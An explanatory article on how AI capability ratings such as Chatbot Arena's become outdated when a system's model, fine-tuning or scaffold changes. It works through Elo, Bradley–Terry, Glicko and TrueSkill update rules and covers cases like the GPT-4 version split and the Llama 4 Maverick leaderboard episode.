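# Updating AI capability estimates after fine-tuning, replacement or scaffold changes

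## What a capability rating measures and which system it belongs to

A capability rating is a number that summarises how an AI system has done in contests or tests. Systems rated together share one scale, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one system beats the other. Chess federations have rated players this way for over sixty years. The best-known example in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in May 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rank language models on a leaderboard that developers, journalists and researchers treat as a standard comparison.

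A capability rating describes a system's past results, but the system can change while its name stays the same. Suppose a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code, has thousands of rated results. If the company running the agent replaces its language model, the agent keeps its name and rating even though nobody has tested it with the new model.

On 27 June 2023, OpenAI's API switched automatically from the March version of GPT-4 to the June version. Chatbot Arena had one entry called GPT-4 and counted votes for both versions towards it. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, later separated the records and found ratings of 1201 for the March version and 1152 for the June version (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A gap of 49 points gives the higher-rated model about a 57% chance of winning a vote.

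LMSYS did not conclude that the June model was worse, because visitors might have brought different prompts or voted differently after the switch, and the March version had never faced the models that joined later. The group therefore put the March version back online, and its win rate against other models did not drop over 1,000 new votes. GPT-3.5-Turbo also changed from a March to a June version, but its rating barely moved, from 1106 to 1112. If the leaderboard had pooled each product's versions into one entry, readers could not have told these two cases apart.

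### Systems and structural changes

A capability rating belongs to a *system*, which is a model together with its scaffold and settings. The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Settings include how much reasoning the model may do before it answers.

*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can differ noticeably. In December 2023, LMSYS listed four models fine-tuned from the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, with ratings from 1045 to 1083.

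*Replacement* means putting a different model behind the same product name, endpoint or scaffold. Some product names are routinely given new models. In OpenAI's interface, for example, "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to whichever model ChatGPT was using. The software developer Simon Willison warned in March 2025 that the name was risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without warning. A developer can also change the system by rebuilding the scaffold around the same model.

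Any of these is a *structural change*, meaning a change that can shift a system's ability at once. A chess player's ability instead drifts gradually, improving over months of practice and declining over years of ageing, so each tournament result is some evidence of how well the player will do at the next one. A language model with fixed weights keeps the same ability until somebody alters the system, and then its ability may jump.

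Some cases fall in between. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, discusses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company offers to the public behind classifiers (programs that screen for unsafe use). Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score taken with them on can become outdated, and a score taken with them off describes a version that the public cannot use. People outside the company would see a run of small retunings as drift, though each one is a small jump.

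### How an Elo rating moves

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, is the simplest *sequential rating system*: it updates ratings after each result instead of going back over the whole record. It starts from an expected score. For a system with rating R facing an opponent with rating Q,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)).

After the match the system's new rating is

R' = R + K(S − E),

where S is the actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and K, the *K-factor*, sets how many points one result can move the rating.

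If a system rated 1200 plays an opponent rated 1300, with K = 16, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If the system wins, its rating becomes 1200 + 16 × (1 − 0.36), about 1210.2. If it loses, its rating falls to about 1194.2. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. When both ratings are accurate, the system wins 36% of such matches, and its gains and losses cancel out on average. If the system has improved, it wins more often than the formula predicts and its rating rises, faster when K is larger.

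A large K puts more weight on recent matches, which suits a fast-improving newcomer but also makes the rating more sensitive to luck. The US Chess Federation therefore lowers K as a player completes more games. LMSYS used Elo when it launched Chatbot Arena and found the ratings too variable. It tried to tune K, and eventually settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the results. This made the ratings more stable but removed the recency weighting that lets Elo follow a change, because recent votes are as likely to come early in a shuffled record as late.

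### Refitting the whole record

In December 2023 LMSYS moved to the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each system i has a positive strength p(i), and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

If we write each strength as 10^(R/400), the Bradley–Terry formula becomes the Elo expected-score formula. The two methods therefore use the same formula to predict a match from ratings, but they find the ratings differently. Elo processes the matches one by one in the order they happened. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the matches together to find the ratings under which the recorded results were most probable, so their order doesn't affect the result.

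Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, make the same distinction between Elo and similar systems, which process a stream of matches, and Bradley–Terry, which uses the counts of wins and ties for each pair. The matches do not have to be votes. They construct theirs from mathematics tests, where one model beats another on a question if it solves the question and the other fails.

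When a system changes but keeps its name, a rating fitted to the whole match record blends the old and new versions. Suppose every opponent has a true rating of 1000. The old system wins half of its 500 matches, so its own rating would be 1000. Its replacement wins 70% of another 500 matches, which corresponds to a rating of about 1147. If all the matches are recorded under one name, the fit uses 600 wins in 1,000 matches and gives about 1070, which is wrong for both systems. Further matches will move the rating towards 1147, but the old matches will keep their full weight.

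LMSYS accepted this in exchange for steadier ratings and better confidence intervals. It held every vote in one place, so it did not need a method like the one used in chess, which organisers anywhere had to be able to apply match by match. Most of its models were also static, since their weights were public and fixed. According to a technical note by Arena, an online (sequential) score adapts when conditions change but never settles on a true value, while a batch score settles if a fixed true value exists and otherwise does not adapt.

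Bradley–Terry assumes that ability is constant, so changes to a system have to be handled by giving each version its own name rather than by the update rule. LMSYS therefore split GPT-4 by version when it switched to Bradley–Terry, and said it would try to pin specific versions of hosted models, which can change without notice.

### Ratings are relative

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every system's rating would not change any prediction. A rating can therefore change even if the system it belongs to has not.

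A system's rating can fall even if the system hasn't changed, and stronger opponents are one cause. Suppose a system rated 1200 keeps playing opponents also rated 1200, and their developers switch them to new models without announcing it, making them 100 points stronger. The system now wins 36% of its matches instead of 50%. With K = 16, it loses about 2.2 points per match on average, and a reader who watches only its rating would think it had got worse.

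The measurement can also change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several cases. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new kind of battle that starts inside an ordinary chat and tends to involve longer and harder prompts, and it warned that scores might shift slightly. Its method for calculating steerability, a score for how well an agent responds to correction, gave no credit to models that needed less correcting. Arena changed the method for that reason on 30 September 2026, so a jump in the score on that date is not evidence about the model.

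### What Arena attaches a rating to

Entry names on Arena now often specify much more than a model. Claude Opus 5 has separate entries for "high" and "max" reasoning effort. In March 2026 Arena added GPT-5.4 running in a named scaffold, with "codex-harness" in the label. In September 2025 it gave the image model Seedream 4 separate entries for the version hosted on the developer's own service and the one hosted on an outside platform. When xAI's grok-imagine-image got a new version, Arena renamed the older entry to include its date and let the plain name refer to the latest version, so the plain name refers to different systems before and after the change.

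Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that publishes an index of benchmark results, also specifies which system it tested. It reported its launch score for Claude Fable 5 with the model at maximum effort "and Opus 4.8 as fallback model", so the score belongs to a system containing two models.

The technical note from Arena also describes a way to rate the parts of a system. In this extended Bradley–Terry model, a system's strength is the sum of terms for its components, such as a model, a framework and a set of tools. Replacing one component then changes only that component's term. This method assumes that a good framework adds the same number of points with every model, and the note does not test this assumption.

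Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, sets the conditions for a listing. Arena collects votes until a model's rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. The developer may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the visitor's question, so the rating belongs to the model with that prompt. A developer that opens a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the public version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can re-evaluate the model.

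### Llama 4 Maverick

An episode from April 2025 helps explain the rule about identical versions. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. Testers then noticed that the version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download.

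LMArena responded on 8 April, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the released version and was updating its policies. The model's answers in those battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

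The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth after LMArena's statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models are often marginal, so the 30-place gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two versions.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, gave another explanation for the uneven quality users were seeing: hosting services had not yet got their implementations right. That is plausible for complaints about those services, since hosting is part of the system. It does not explain the Arena result. The votes there were real, but they were for an experimental chat version that Meta acknowledged entering and that the public did not have.

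### Retired models and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A rating can also go out of date when its system hasn't changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using about two million battles and 243 public models. It found that Arena had retired 205 of the models without telling their developers, by cutting the rate at which they appeared in battles to nearly zero. Arena's code officially listed 47 as retired. Retirement was somewhat more common among open models (88 to 89%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

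A retired model's rating is based on prompts from when it was active, and prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A Bradley–Terry fit can use shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other, but only if match conditions stay the same and a chain of matches connects every model.

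Singh and colleagues simulated battles between four models on two kinds of task. One model, B, beat another, D, 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. The simulation ran 1,000 battles mostly on the first task, then 1,000 that shifted towards the second. When D was removed halfway through, the final order of all four models differed from the order when D stayed throughout. This shows that retiring a model can reorder a ranking, but not how much retirements reordered Arena's, because Singh and colleagues chose the win probabilities themselves.

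LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted part of the criticism and promised to explain more clearly how the site retires models and to mark retired models explicitly. The reply does not rebut the figure of 205 or give another count. Under its current policy, Arena keeps a public list of all models retired from battles. Their old battles still count in the fit. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to less common kinds of battles, partly to offset the lack of new votes for retired models.

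LMArena disputed the findings on private testing much more strongly. Singh and colleagues had found that some developers tested many variants in private and published only the best one. Meta tested 27 before Llama 4. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Their simulation showed a gain of around 50 points from testing 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on a spread of ability that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

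Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But they seem to agree that the remedy for an inflated starting score is new votes. When a model was tested anonymously before its public release, Arena now marks its score as "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the release.

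### The cost of a separate entry

Giving every version its own entry prevents outdated ratings, but it discards the old evidence and leaves each new version unrated at first.

If votes are independent and opponents are evenly matched with known ratings, the 95% interval around a new entry's rating is about ±68 points after 100 votes and ±22 after 1,000. So even at the 1,000-vote minimum, a new entry's rating cannot reliably show a ten-point change. Singh and colleagues entered the same model on Arena twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with an interval of roughly ±20 points. They took the gap as a sign that repeated entries give an advantage. LMArena answered that the intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise, which is the better reading of this one comparison.

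Arena gets votes quickly but still does not rate a new model on all its leaderboards at once. GPT-6 Astra joined the web-development leaderboard on 5 September 2026, the agent leaderboard on 8 September and the text leaderboard on 11 September. A company that tests its own agent on hour-long tasks would need 1,000 hours of running time to get the same number of results, and its agent may well have changed again by then.

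Arena sometimes discards a model's old votes without giving the model a new name. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gave no reason in the changelog entry.

Whether the discarded votes were worth keeping depends on the change. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, the March version's rating of 1106 would have been a close first guess for the June version's 1112. For GPT-4, the same method would have given a guess 49 points too high. A rater with some idea of how far that kind of change usually moves a system can carry over part of the old record, rather than keeping or discarding all of it.

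## Working out how long an Elo rating lags behind a sudden change

If a rater keeps the old Elo rating after a change, new matches will move it towards the new ability. The number of games this takes depends mainly on the K-factor, and the expected-score formula is enough to calculate that number, given a few simplifying assumptions.

### How fast the gap closes

For example, a coding agent might have an accurate rating of 1200 until its developer replaces its model, which raises its true rating to 1350. The *lag*, the remaining gap between the agent's current rating and its true rating, starts at 150 points. We assume for now that the opponents are about as strong as the agent and that their own ratings are correct and fixed. Test tasks of known difficulty could replace the opponents.

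After each game Elo adds K(S − E) to the rating. The average of S depends on the agent's true ability, while E depends on its rating. The average change per game is therefore K times the difference between two expected scores, one calculated from 1350 and the other from 1200. For small gaps this difference is close to the gap multiplied by the slope of the expected-score curve:

slope = (ln 10 / 400) × E(1 − E).

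Between equals E is 0.5, so the slope is about 0.00144 per rating point. Ten extra points of ability raise the win rate against an equal opponent by about 1.4 percentage points. Each game then closes, on average, a fraction 0.00144K of the gap, and after n games

remaining gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.00144K)^n.

With K = 32, each game closes about 4.6% of the remaining gap between the rating and the system's new strength, so the gap halves in about 15 games. With K = 4, each game closes 0.58%, and halving takes about 120 games. For other values of K, the half-life is roughly 480/K games. A gap of 20 points has the same half-life as a gap of 150, and the number of games the old system had played doesn't affect it.

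*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives the same result in another form. The gap shrinks with a time constant of 4s/K games, where s is about 174 for the usual chess scale. After one time constant, 37% of the original gap remains. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is that a rating has settled after two to three time constants, or 43 to 65 games for K = 32 and about 350 to 520 for K = 4.

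FIDE, the international chess federation, starts players at K = 40, lowers this to 20 after 30 rated games, and sets it permanently to 10 once a player reaches 2400, according to Robbins's *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*. At these K values, the half-lives are about 12, 24 and 48 games. This schedule works reasonably well for people, whose ability tends to settle. It would work poorly for AI agents, because the rating of an agent with a long record would already be adjusting slowly when somebody replaced its model.

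### The price of a large K

The extra noise that comes with a large K can also be calculated. Against an equal opponent, a win adds K/2 points and a loss removes K/2, so each result adds K²/4 to the variance of the rating. The pull back towards the true ability removes a fraction of about 2 × 0.00144K of the existing variance per game. The two balance when

variance = sK/2,

again with s at about 174. The standard deviation is the square root of this: about 53 points at K = 32 and 19 points at K = 4. This noise never goes away, however many games the agent plays.

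Szczecinski checked the formula by simulating 30 players 200 times. With K averaging 20, the formula gave a variance of 1,740 and the simulation gave about 1,762. With K = 60, the formula gave 5,220 and the simulation gave 5,807, so the formula somewhat understates the noise when K is very large.

Under the same assumptions, a fresh Bradley–Terry fit would need 8s/K games to be as precise as an Elo rating, or about 43 games at K = 32 and 350 at K = 4. This is true even if the agent has played thousands of games. To be 84% sure which of two agents is better, we would need a gap between their ratings of about 75 points at K = 32, or 26 points at K = 4.

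Chess players have argued about this trade-off too. Magnus Carlsen, then the top-rated player, wanted to reach a rating of 2900 and suggested that he would have a reasonable chance with K = 15 instead of the K = 10 set by FIDE's rules. Bendre, Maharaj and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900*, simulated his next 200 games and found that raising K from 10 to 15 increased his chance of reaching 2900 at some point from 4.5% to 18%. Both simulations assumed the same level of play and mix of opponents as in 2020–2022, so the increase came only from his rating being more volatile.

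Ties reduce the noise in ratings. Carlsen's rating changes had a standard deviation of 2.67 points per game, compared with 5 for a player at K = 10 who only won or lost against equal opponents. The 53 and 19 points above assume no ties, so ratings on a leaderboard with many ties would be steadier.

### A 150-point jump at two settings

The table shows how the rating responds to the agent's 150-point jump under the assumptions above. "Typical error" combines the remaining gap with the noise by adding their squares and taking the square root.

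| Games since the change | Gap left, K = 32 | Typical error, K = 32 | Gap left, K = 4 | Typical error, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 159 | 150 | 151 |
| 15 | 74 | 91 | 138 | 139 |
| 30 | 36 | 64 | 126 | 128 |
| 60 | 9 | 53 | 106 | 108 |
| 120 | 1 | 53 | 75 | 77 |
| 240 | 0 | 53 | 38 | 42 |
| 500 | 0 | 53 | 8 | 20 |

The larger K gives the better estimate for roughly the first 190 games, and the smaller K does after that. If developers change the agent every hundred games, K = 4 never becomes the more accurate choice.

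The approximation works fairly well for a jump of this size. If the opponents stay at the agent's old level of 1200, the first halving takes about 16 games for K = 32 and 131 for K = 4 under the exact curve, compared with 15 and 120 under the approximation. The approximation fails for large jumps. After a 400-point jump at K = 32, the first halving takes about 25 games and the second about 33. At best, the agent wins every game, and a win against an opponent with the same rating adds only K/2 points, however much the agent has improved.

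Mismatched opponents also slow the correction. An agent wins 91% of its games against opponents 400 points below its true level. The slope of the expected-score curve there is a third of its value between equals, so the half-life triples, to about 45 games at K = 32. An agent that passes nearly every test can therefore keep an outdated rating for a long time.

Robbins simulated a large population of players who all started with a rating of 1500. Their true abilities were spread around 1500 with a standard deviation of 200, and he matched them at random for 250 rounds. A larger K reduced the average error faster but left it at a higher level, as the formulas predict. By Szczecinski's rule of thumb, ratings with K = 10 should have settled after about 140 to 210 games, but in Robbins's simulation they still hadn't after 250. One-sided matches and the opponents' own inaccurate starting ratings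 probably explain much of the difference.

The result of his short-season simulation is closer to what the linear formula gives. With 30 teams, 17 games each and K = 20, the average error at the end was still above 100 points. It would have started at about 160, and the formula gives a remaining error of about 97 points before noise is added.

### A fit to the whole record

A Bradley–Terry fit that pools both versions adjusts far more slowly when the old record is long. Suppose the agent won half of its 10,000 games against opponents rated 1200 before the change, then plays 1,000 more against opponents with the same rating. Its new ability of 1350 gives it a 70% win rate, so it has now won about 5,703 of 11,000 games. The fitted rating is 1213, roughly one eleventh of the way from 1200 to 1350, because only one eleventh of the results are new.

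With m old results and n new ones, the remaining gap is roughly m/(m + n) of the original. The fit therefore needs about as many new results as old ones (9,000 here) to close half the gap, and about nine times as many new results as old ones to close 90% of it. By contrast, after the same 1,000 games an Elo rating would on average be within a point of 1350 even at K = 4, though it would still have its 19 points of noise.

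The fit also looks more trustworthy than it is. The usual 95% interval from 11,000 games is about ±6.5 points, but its centre is 137 points too low. The calculation assumes that one fixed ability produced all the results. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes the same problem in rating systems that treat skill as static, where the uncertainty in a rating eventually becomes so small that new results hardly change it. The paper's remedy is to increase that uncertainty between contests.

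### What theory guarantees when abilities change

The calculations so far follow one agent and assume its opponents' ratings are correct. In practice, a rater estimates everyone's ratings at once from the same matches. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) studies that case for players whose true abilities never change. It proves that Elo ratings, averaged over a long enough period, are close to the true ones with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, Elo can match the best known methods that process all the results together.

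Elo ratings can be systematically off even after they have settled. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's bounds on this bias and on the variance both grow in proportion to the step size. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) also reports biased ratings in simulations, and proves that the spread of ratings settles exponentially fast. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti left open whether Elo could provably keep up with changing abilities.

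Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains*, answers this for a pool in which true ratings and the choice of opponents may both change between matches. He adds up the squared rating errors of everyone in the pool and shows that, after t matches,

expected squared error ≤ (1 − κ)^(t−1) × initial squared error + Δ/κ + 2η²/κ.

Here η is the step size, or K/174 on the chess scale. Δ is an upper bound on how far the true ratings are expected to move between consecutive matches. κ is the share of the squared error that each match is guaranteed to remove on average, and is proportional to η.

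The bound has three parts. The first is the initial error, which shrinks by a constant factor with every match. The drift part, Δ/κ, is the error that builds up because abilities keep changing and the ratings lag behind. The noise part, 2η²/κ, comes from randomness in match results. Since κ is proportional to the step size η, a larger step reduces the drift part but increases the noise part. The best step size is proportional to the square root of Δ, so if the drift quadruples, the step should double.

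We can see the same square-root rule in the coding agent. Suppose its ability jumps by J points, up or down, once every N games. Using the half-life and noise formulas, the K with the smallest average squared error is

K = 2J/√N.

For jumps of 150 points every 10,000 games, this gives a K of about 3 and a typical error of about 23 points. If the jumps come every 1,000 games, K is about 9.5 and the error about 41 points. If they come every 100 games, K is about 30 and the error about 72 points. So even a well-chosen K leaves a large error when changes are frequent.

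The best K also depends on what the rating is for. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) describes the same trade-off between lag and volatility. In one of its simulated scenarios, a step size of 1.3 (on the paper's own scale) gave the most accurate Elo estimates, while 0.6 was best for ranking people.

### Which of Zanetti's theorems cover a sudden change

The bound above applies to the average error. Zanetti also proves two theorems that hold with high probability, and they treat sudden changes differently.

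Theorem 28 bounds the error in the ratings at a single moment. It assumes a limit on how far the true ratings and the pattern of matches can move in one step, which Zanetti says essentially rules out abrupt changes. The error bound grows with this limit, so a limit high enough to allow a model replacement would make the guarantee very weak.

Theorem 29 compares the average rating over a long run of matches with the average true ability over the same run. It allows occasional abrupt changes as long as the expected drift stays small. But if the model is replaced partway through the run, the average true ability mixes the old system's ability with the new one's. The theorem is therefore more useful for studying a past season than for estimating how good the agent is today.

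Scheduled releases raise a further difficulty because the limit on expected drift has to hold before every match. A small chance of a jump at any time can satisfy that limit, but a jump that is certain to happen on a known date violates it unless Δ changes with time. Zanetti notes that his arguments extend to limits that vary in this way.

For a single jump, the bound on average error is more useful than either theorem. If we start counting matches at the change and nothing changes afterwards, Δ is zero. The gap left by the jump is then the initial error, which fades exponentially until only the noise remains. The half-life calculation showed the same behaviour, but here it is proved for a whole pool without assuming that anybody's rating is correct.

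However, the guaranteed speed is much too pessimistic for planning. In a pool where every pair is equally likely to meet and all true ratings lie within about 174 points of the average (about the narrowest range in Zanetti's setup), his κ implies a correction over 200 times slower than the linear calculation does. The bound shows how the error depends on K and on drift, but the half-life formula is better for estimating how many games the correction will take.

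### Effects on the opponents' ratings

Every point the improved agent gains comes from an opponent that has not become worse. At K = 32, an opponent rated 1200 loses about 6.5 points per game on average to an agent that is also rated 1200 but plays at 1350. During the first half-life, the opponents lose about 75 points in total. If 15 opponents share the loss, each loses 5 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

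In a small pool the distortion is larger. Suppose the agent plays only three opponents, and they play nobody else. The total of the four ratings stays fixed, so apart from noise they settle with the agent at 1312.5 and each opponent at 1162.5. The 150-point difference is correct, and so are the predicted win rates, but each of the three unchanged opponents has lost 37.5 points since last month.

While the ratings are still adjusting, the errors in opponents' ratings depend on who played whom. Opponents that play the agent soon after it improves lose the most points, and then take points from their own later opponents because their ratings are too low. A fit to the whole record also underrates an opponent that met only the improved version, because it judges that opponent's losses against a single rating that blends the agent's old and new strength.

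These errors take longest to disappear when groups within the pool rarely play each other. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated two groups of 20 players in which only one pair could play across groups. The ratings approached the true values far more slowly when they drew matches uniformly at random than when they chose that pair more often.

### From games to months

The half-life is measured in games played by the changed system. If 30 systems play equally often and matches happen one at a time, each system plays in one match out of 15, so a half-life of 15 games is about 225 matches across the pool.

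Even an active player's rating can take a long time to catch up. Carlsen played 78 classical games in 2019. At that pace, with K = 10, his rating would take about seven months to make up half of a sudden change in his strength. He played only 110 classical games over 2020–2022, a pace at which it would take more than a year. National football teams play even less often. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's ranking and found that it had not converged for the vast majority of teams.

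Learning more from each game might also shorten the lag. In *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026) tried this by adding a correction to Elo based on the quality of individual moves, as judged by a chess engine. They tested it on players with at least 100 rated games on the website Lichess. During periods of rising or falling skill, the corrected rating reached each new level only 0.28 games earlier than plain Elo on average.

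That gain is small, but the test was not designed for sudden jumps. Zhou and colleagues identified periods of change from trends in the Elo ratings, so they measured how far ahead of Elo their method was, not how far either rating was from the truth. The result is weak evidence about an agent whose model has just been replaced. In that case, a detailed record of one long task might reveal much more.

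For an agent that completes five rated tasks a week, a half-life of 15 games is three weeks and one of 120 games is almost six months. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the agent completes about 65 tasks between replacements. In that time, a 150-point gap shrinks to about 7 points with K = 32, but only to about 103 points with K = 4.

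## Choosing a rating system that adjusts faster

With a fixed K-factor, making an Elo rating adjust faster also makes it noisier. Glicko, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill avoid this tradeoff by taking large steps while a rating is uncertain and small steps once many results support it. Each stores a rating together with a *rating deviation*, a standard deviation that measures the rating's uncertainty. Each is an approximate *filter*, a method that tracks a changing quantity by weighing the old estimate against new measurements according to their uncertainties.

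### Glicko and the value of one game

The statistician Mark Glickman designed Glicko in 1995 as an extension of Elo. It divides time into rating periods and treats a player's strength as constant within each one. Hua, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling*, set out the update. For a system with rating R and deviation σ that plays opponents j = 1, 2, … in a period,

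1/σ₁² = 1/σ² + 1/δ²

R' = R + b σ₁² × Σ g(j) (S(j) − E(j))

σ'² = σ₁² + c².

Here b is (ln 10)/400, or about 0.00576, and S and E are the actual and expected scores, as in Elo. The factor g(j) = 1/√(1 + 3b²σ(j)²/π²) gives less weight to games against opponents whose ratings are uncertain, and it also multiplies the rating difference inside E. The information in the period's games is 1/δ² = b² Σ g(j)² E(j)(1 − E(j)). The constant c² makes the deviation grow between periods, because players' abilities may change.

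The product bσ₁² serves as Elo's K-factor. For one game against an equal opponent whose rating is precisely known, a deviation of 30 gives an effective K of about 5, and a deviation of 150 gives about 109.

In such a game g is 1 and E is 0.5, so δ is 2/b, or about 347 points. One even game therefore carries as much information as a direct measurement of ability with a standard deviation of 347 points, and n games carry as much as a measurement with a standard deviation of 347/√n. After a jump in ability, the share of it that the rating has covered after n games is on average

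share = σ² / (σ² + 347²/n).

The figure of 347 is a best case. It rises to about 365 if the opponents have deviations of 100, and to about 604 if they are 400 points weaker. Luck also raises it. *Paired Comparisons for Games of Chance* (Cowan, 2023) describes a game that is sometimes a real chess match and otherwise a coin flip. If a coin decided one game in five, the figure would be 347/0.8, or 434, and the rater would need over 50% more games.

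The coding agent from before was rated 1200 when a new model raised its ability to 1350. Fifty games against evenly matched opponents measure its ability with a standard deviation of 49 points. If the agent's rating deviation was 30 when the model changed, those games raise its rating by 900/(900 + 2,414) of the jump, or about 27%, to 1241. Its rating deviation also shrinks to 26, even though the rating is still 109 points too low.

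### Why routine growth is too small

That example left out the routine growth c², but including it barely helps. Suppose the agent plays one game per rating period and its deviation holds steady at 30. Then c must be about 2.6 points to balance the information from each game. This allows for a drift of about 18 points over 50 games, whereas the new model moved the agent 150 points at once. Including the growth raises the share of the jump that the rating covers after 50 games from 27% to 31%.

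A rater could make c much larger. A c of about 60 points per game would hold the deviation at 150, but it would also keep the effective K at 109, and the rating would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 100 points.

Glicko also adds uncertainty at the wrong times. It adds the same c² in every period, which makes sense for chess players, who may lose skill when they don't play. An untested model with fixed weights doesn't lose skill, so its deviation grows for no reason. An agent whose model was replaced yesterday gets the same small increase as an unchanged one.

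The problem is worse if the deviation never grows, because it then shrinks until new results hardly affect the rating, as in the systems mentioned earlier that treat skill as static. Hua and colleagues set a lower bound on the variance so that ratings don't stop changing. A lower bound of 30 on the deviation keeps the effective K from falling below about 5, but ratings still adjust slowly at that level.

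### Glicko-2 and TrueSkill

Glicko-2 replaces the constant c with a *volatility* ν, estimated separately for each player. Let v be the variance of the period's evidence (347²/n for even games) and let Δ be the rating change that the period's results would suggest on their own. Glicko-2 chooses the new volatility ν' that maximises

−½ ln(σ² + v + ν'²) − Δ² / (2(σ² + v + ν'²)) − (ln ν'² − ln ν²)² / (2τ²).

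The first two terms favour a volatility that would make the observed Δ unsurprising. The last term penalises any departure from the old volatility, and the constant τ sets how strict this penalty is. Finding the maximum takes an iterative search, unlike the direct formulas of Elo and Glicko. The update is then

1/σ'² = 1/(σ² + ν'²) + 1/v, and R' = R + (σ'²/v) × Δ.

In Glicko-2, a single jump in performance after a model replacement hardly changes the volatility. Suppose τ = 0.5 and an agent with a deviation of 30 and a volatility of 10 points wins 35 of 50 games against opponents rated 1200. These results suggest a rating change of 139 points, but the volatility rises only to about 10.1, and the rating moves about 29% of the suggested amount. Glicko-2 is better suited to players whose results keep differing from its predictions over many rating periods.

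TrueSkill is Microsoft's system for Xbox Live, and it also handles teams and games with many players. It assumes that a player's performance in a game is their skill plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, and that the better performance wins. Before each game it adds a constant γ² to the variance σ² of each player's skill. For two players and no draws, the winner's update is

R' = R + (σ²/C) × V(t)

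σ'² = σ² × (1 − (σ²/C²) × V(t)(V(t) + t)).

Here C² is 2β² plus both players' variances, and t is the difference between the winner's and loser's ratings (winner minus loser) divided by C. V(t) is the standard normal density at t divided by the cumulative probability up to t. It is large when the winner was the underdog, so upsets move ratings most. The loser's rating falls by the loser's variance times V(t)/C.

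TrueSkill has the same difficulty with jumps. An even game in TrueSkill is as informative as one in Glicko if β is about 196 points on the chess scale. If γ is a fiftieth of β, or about 4 points per game, a regular player's deviation settles near 37, and the gap between rating and true skill after a jump takes about 61 games to halve.

### Raising the deviation at a known change

The simplest fix is for the rater to raise the deviation by hand when the system changes. If such changes typically move ability by J points in either direction, and the old deviation is σ, the new deviation is √(σ² + J²). With σ = 30 and J = 147, it is 150. The rating itself can stay the same unless there is reason to expect an improvement or a decline.

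After 50 games, the agent's rating now covers about 90% of the jump, or 22,500/(22,500 + 2,414), and reaches 1335 with a deviation of 47. These shares use the linear approximation. If the opponents stay at 1200 and all 50 games fall in one rating period, the exact curve gives about 85% here and about 26% when the starting deviation is 30.

The table follows both versions of the agent without routine growth. "Typical error" again combines the remaining gap with the noise.

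| Games since the change | Jump covered, deviation 30 | Typical error, deviation 30 | Jump covered, deviation 150 | Typical error, deviation 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 138 | 74% | 77 |
| 30 | 18% | 126 | 85% | 59 |
| 60 | 31% | 107 | 92% | 43 |
| 120 | 47% | 82 | 96% | 31 |
| 240 | 64% | 57 | 98% | 22 |
| 500 | 79% | 35 | 99% | 15 |

Raising the deviation gives a smaller error at every point in this table than Elo with K = 32 or K = 4 did for the same jump. The effective K starts at 109, then falls automatically to 45 by the tenth game and about 13 by the fiftieth.

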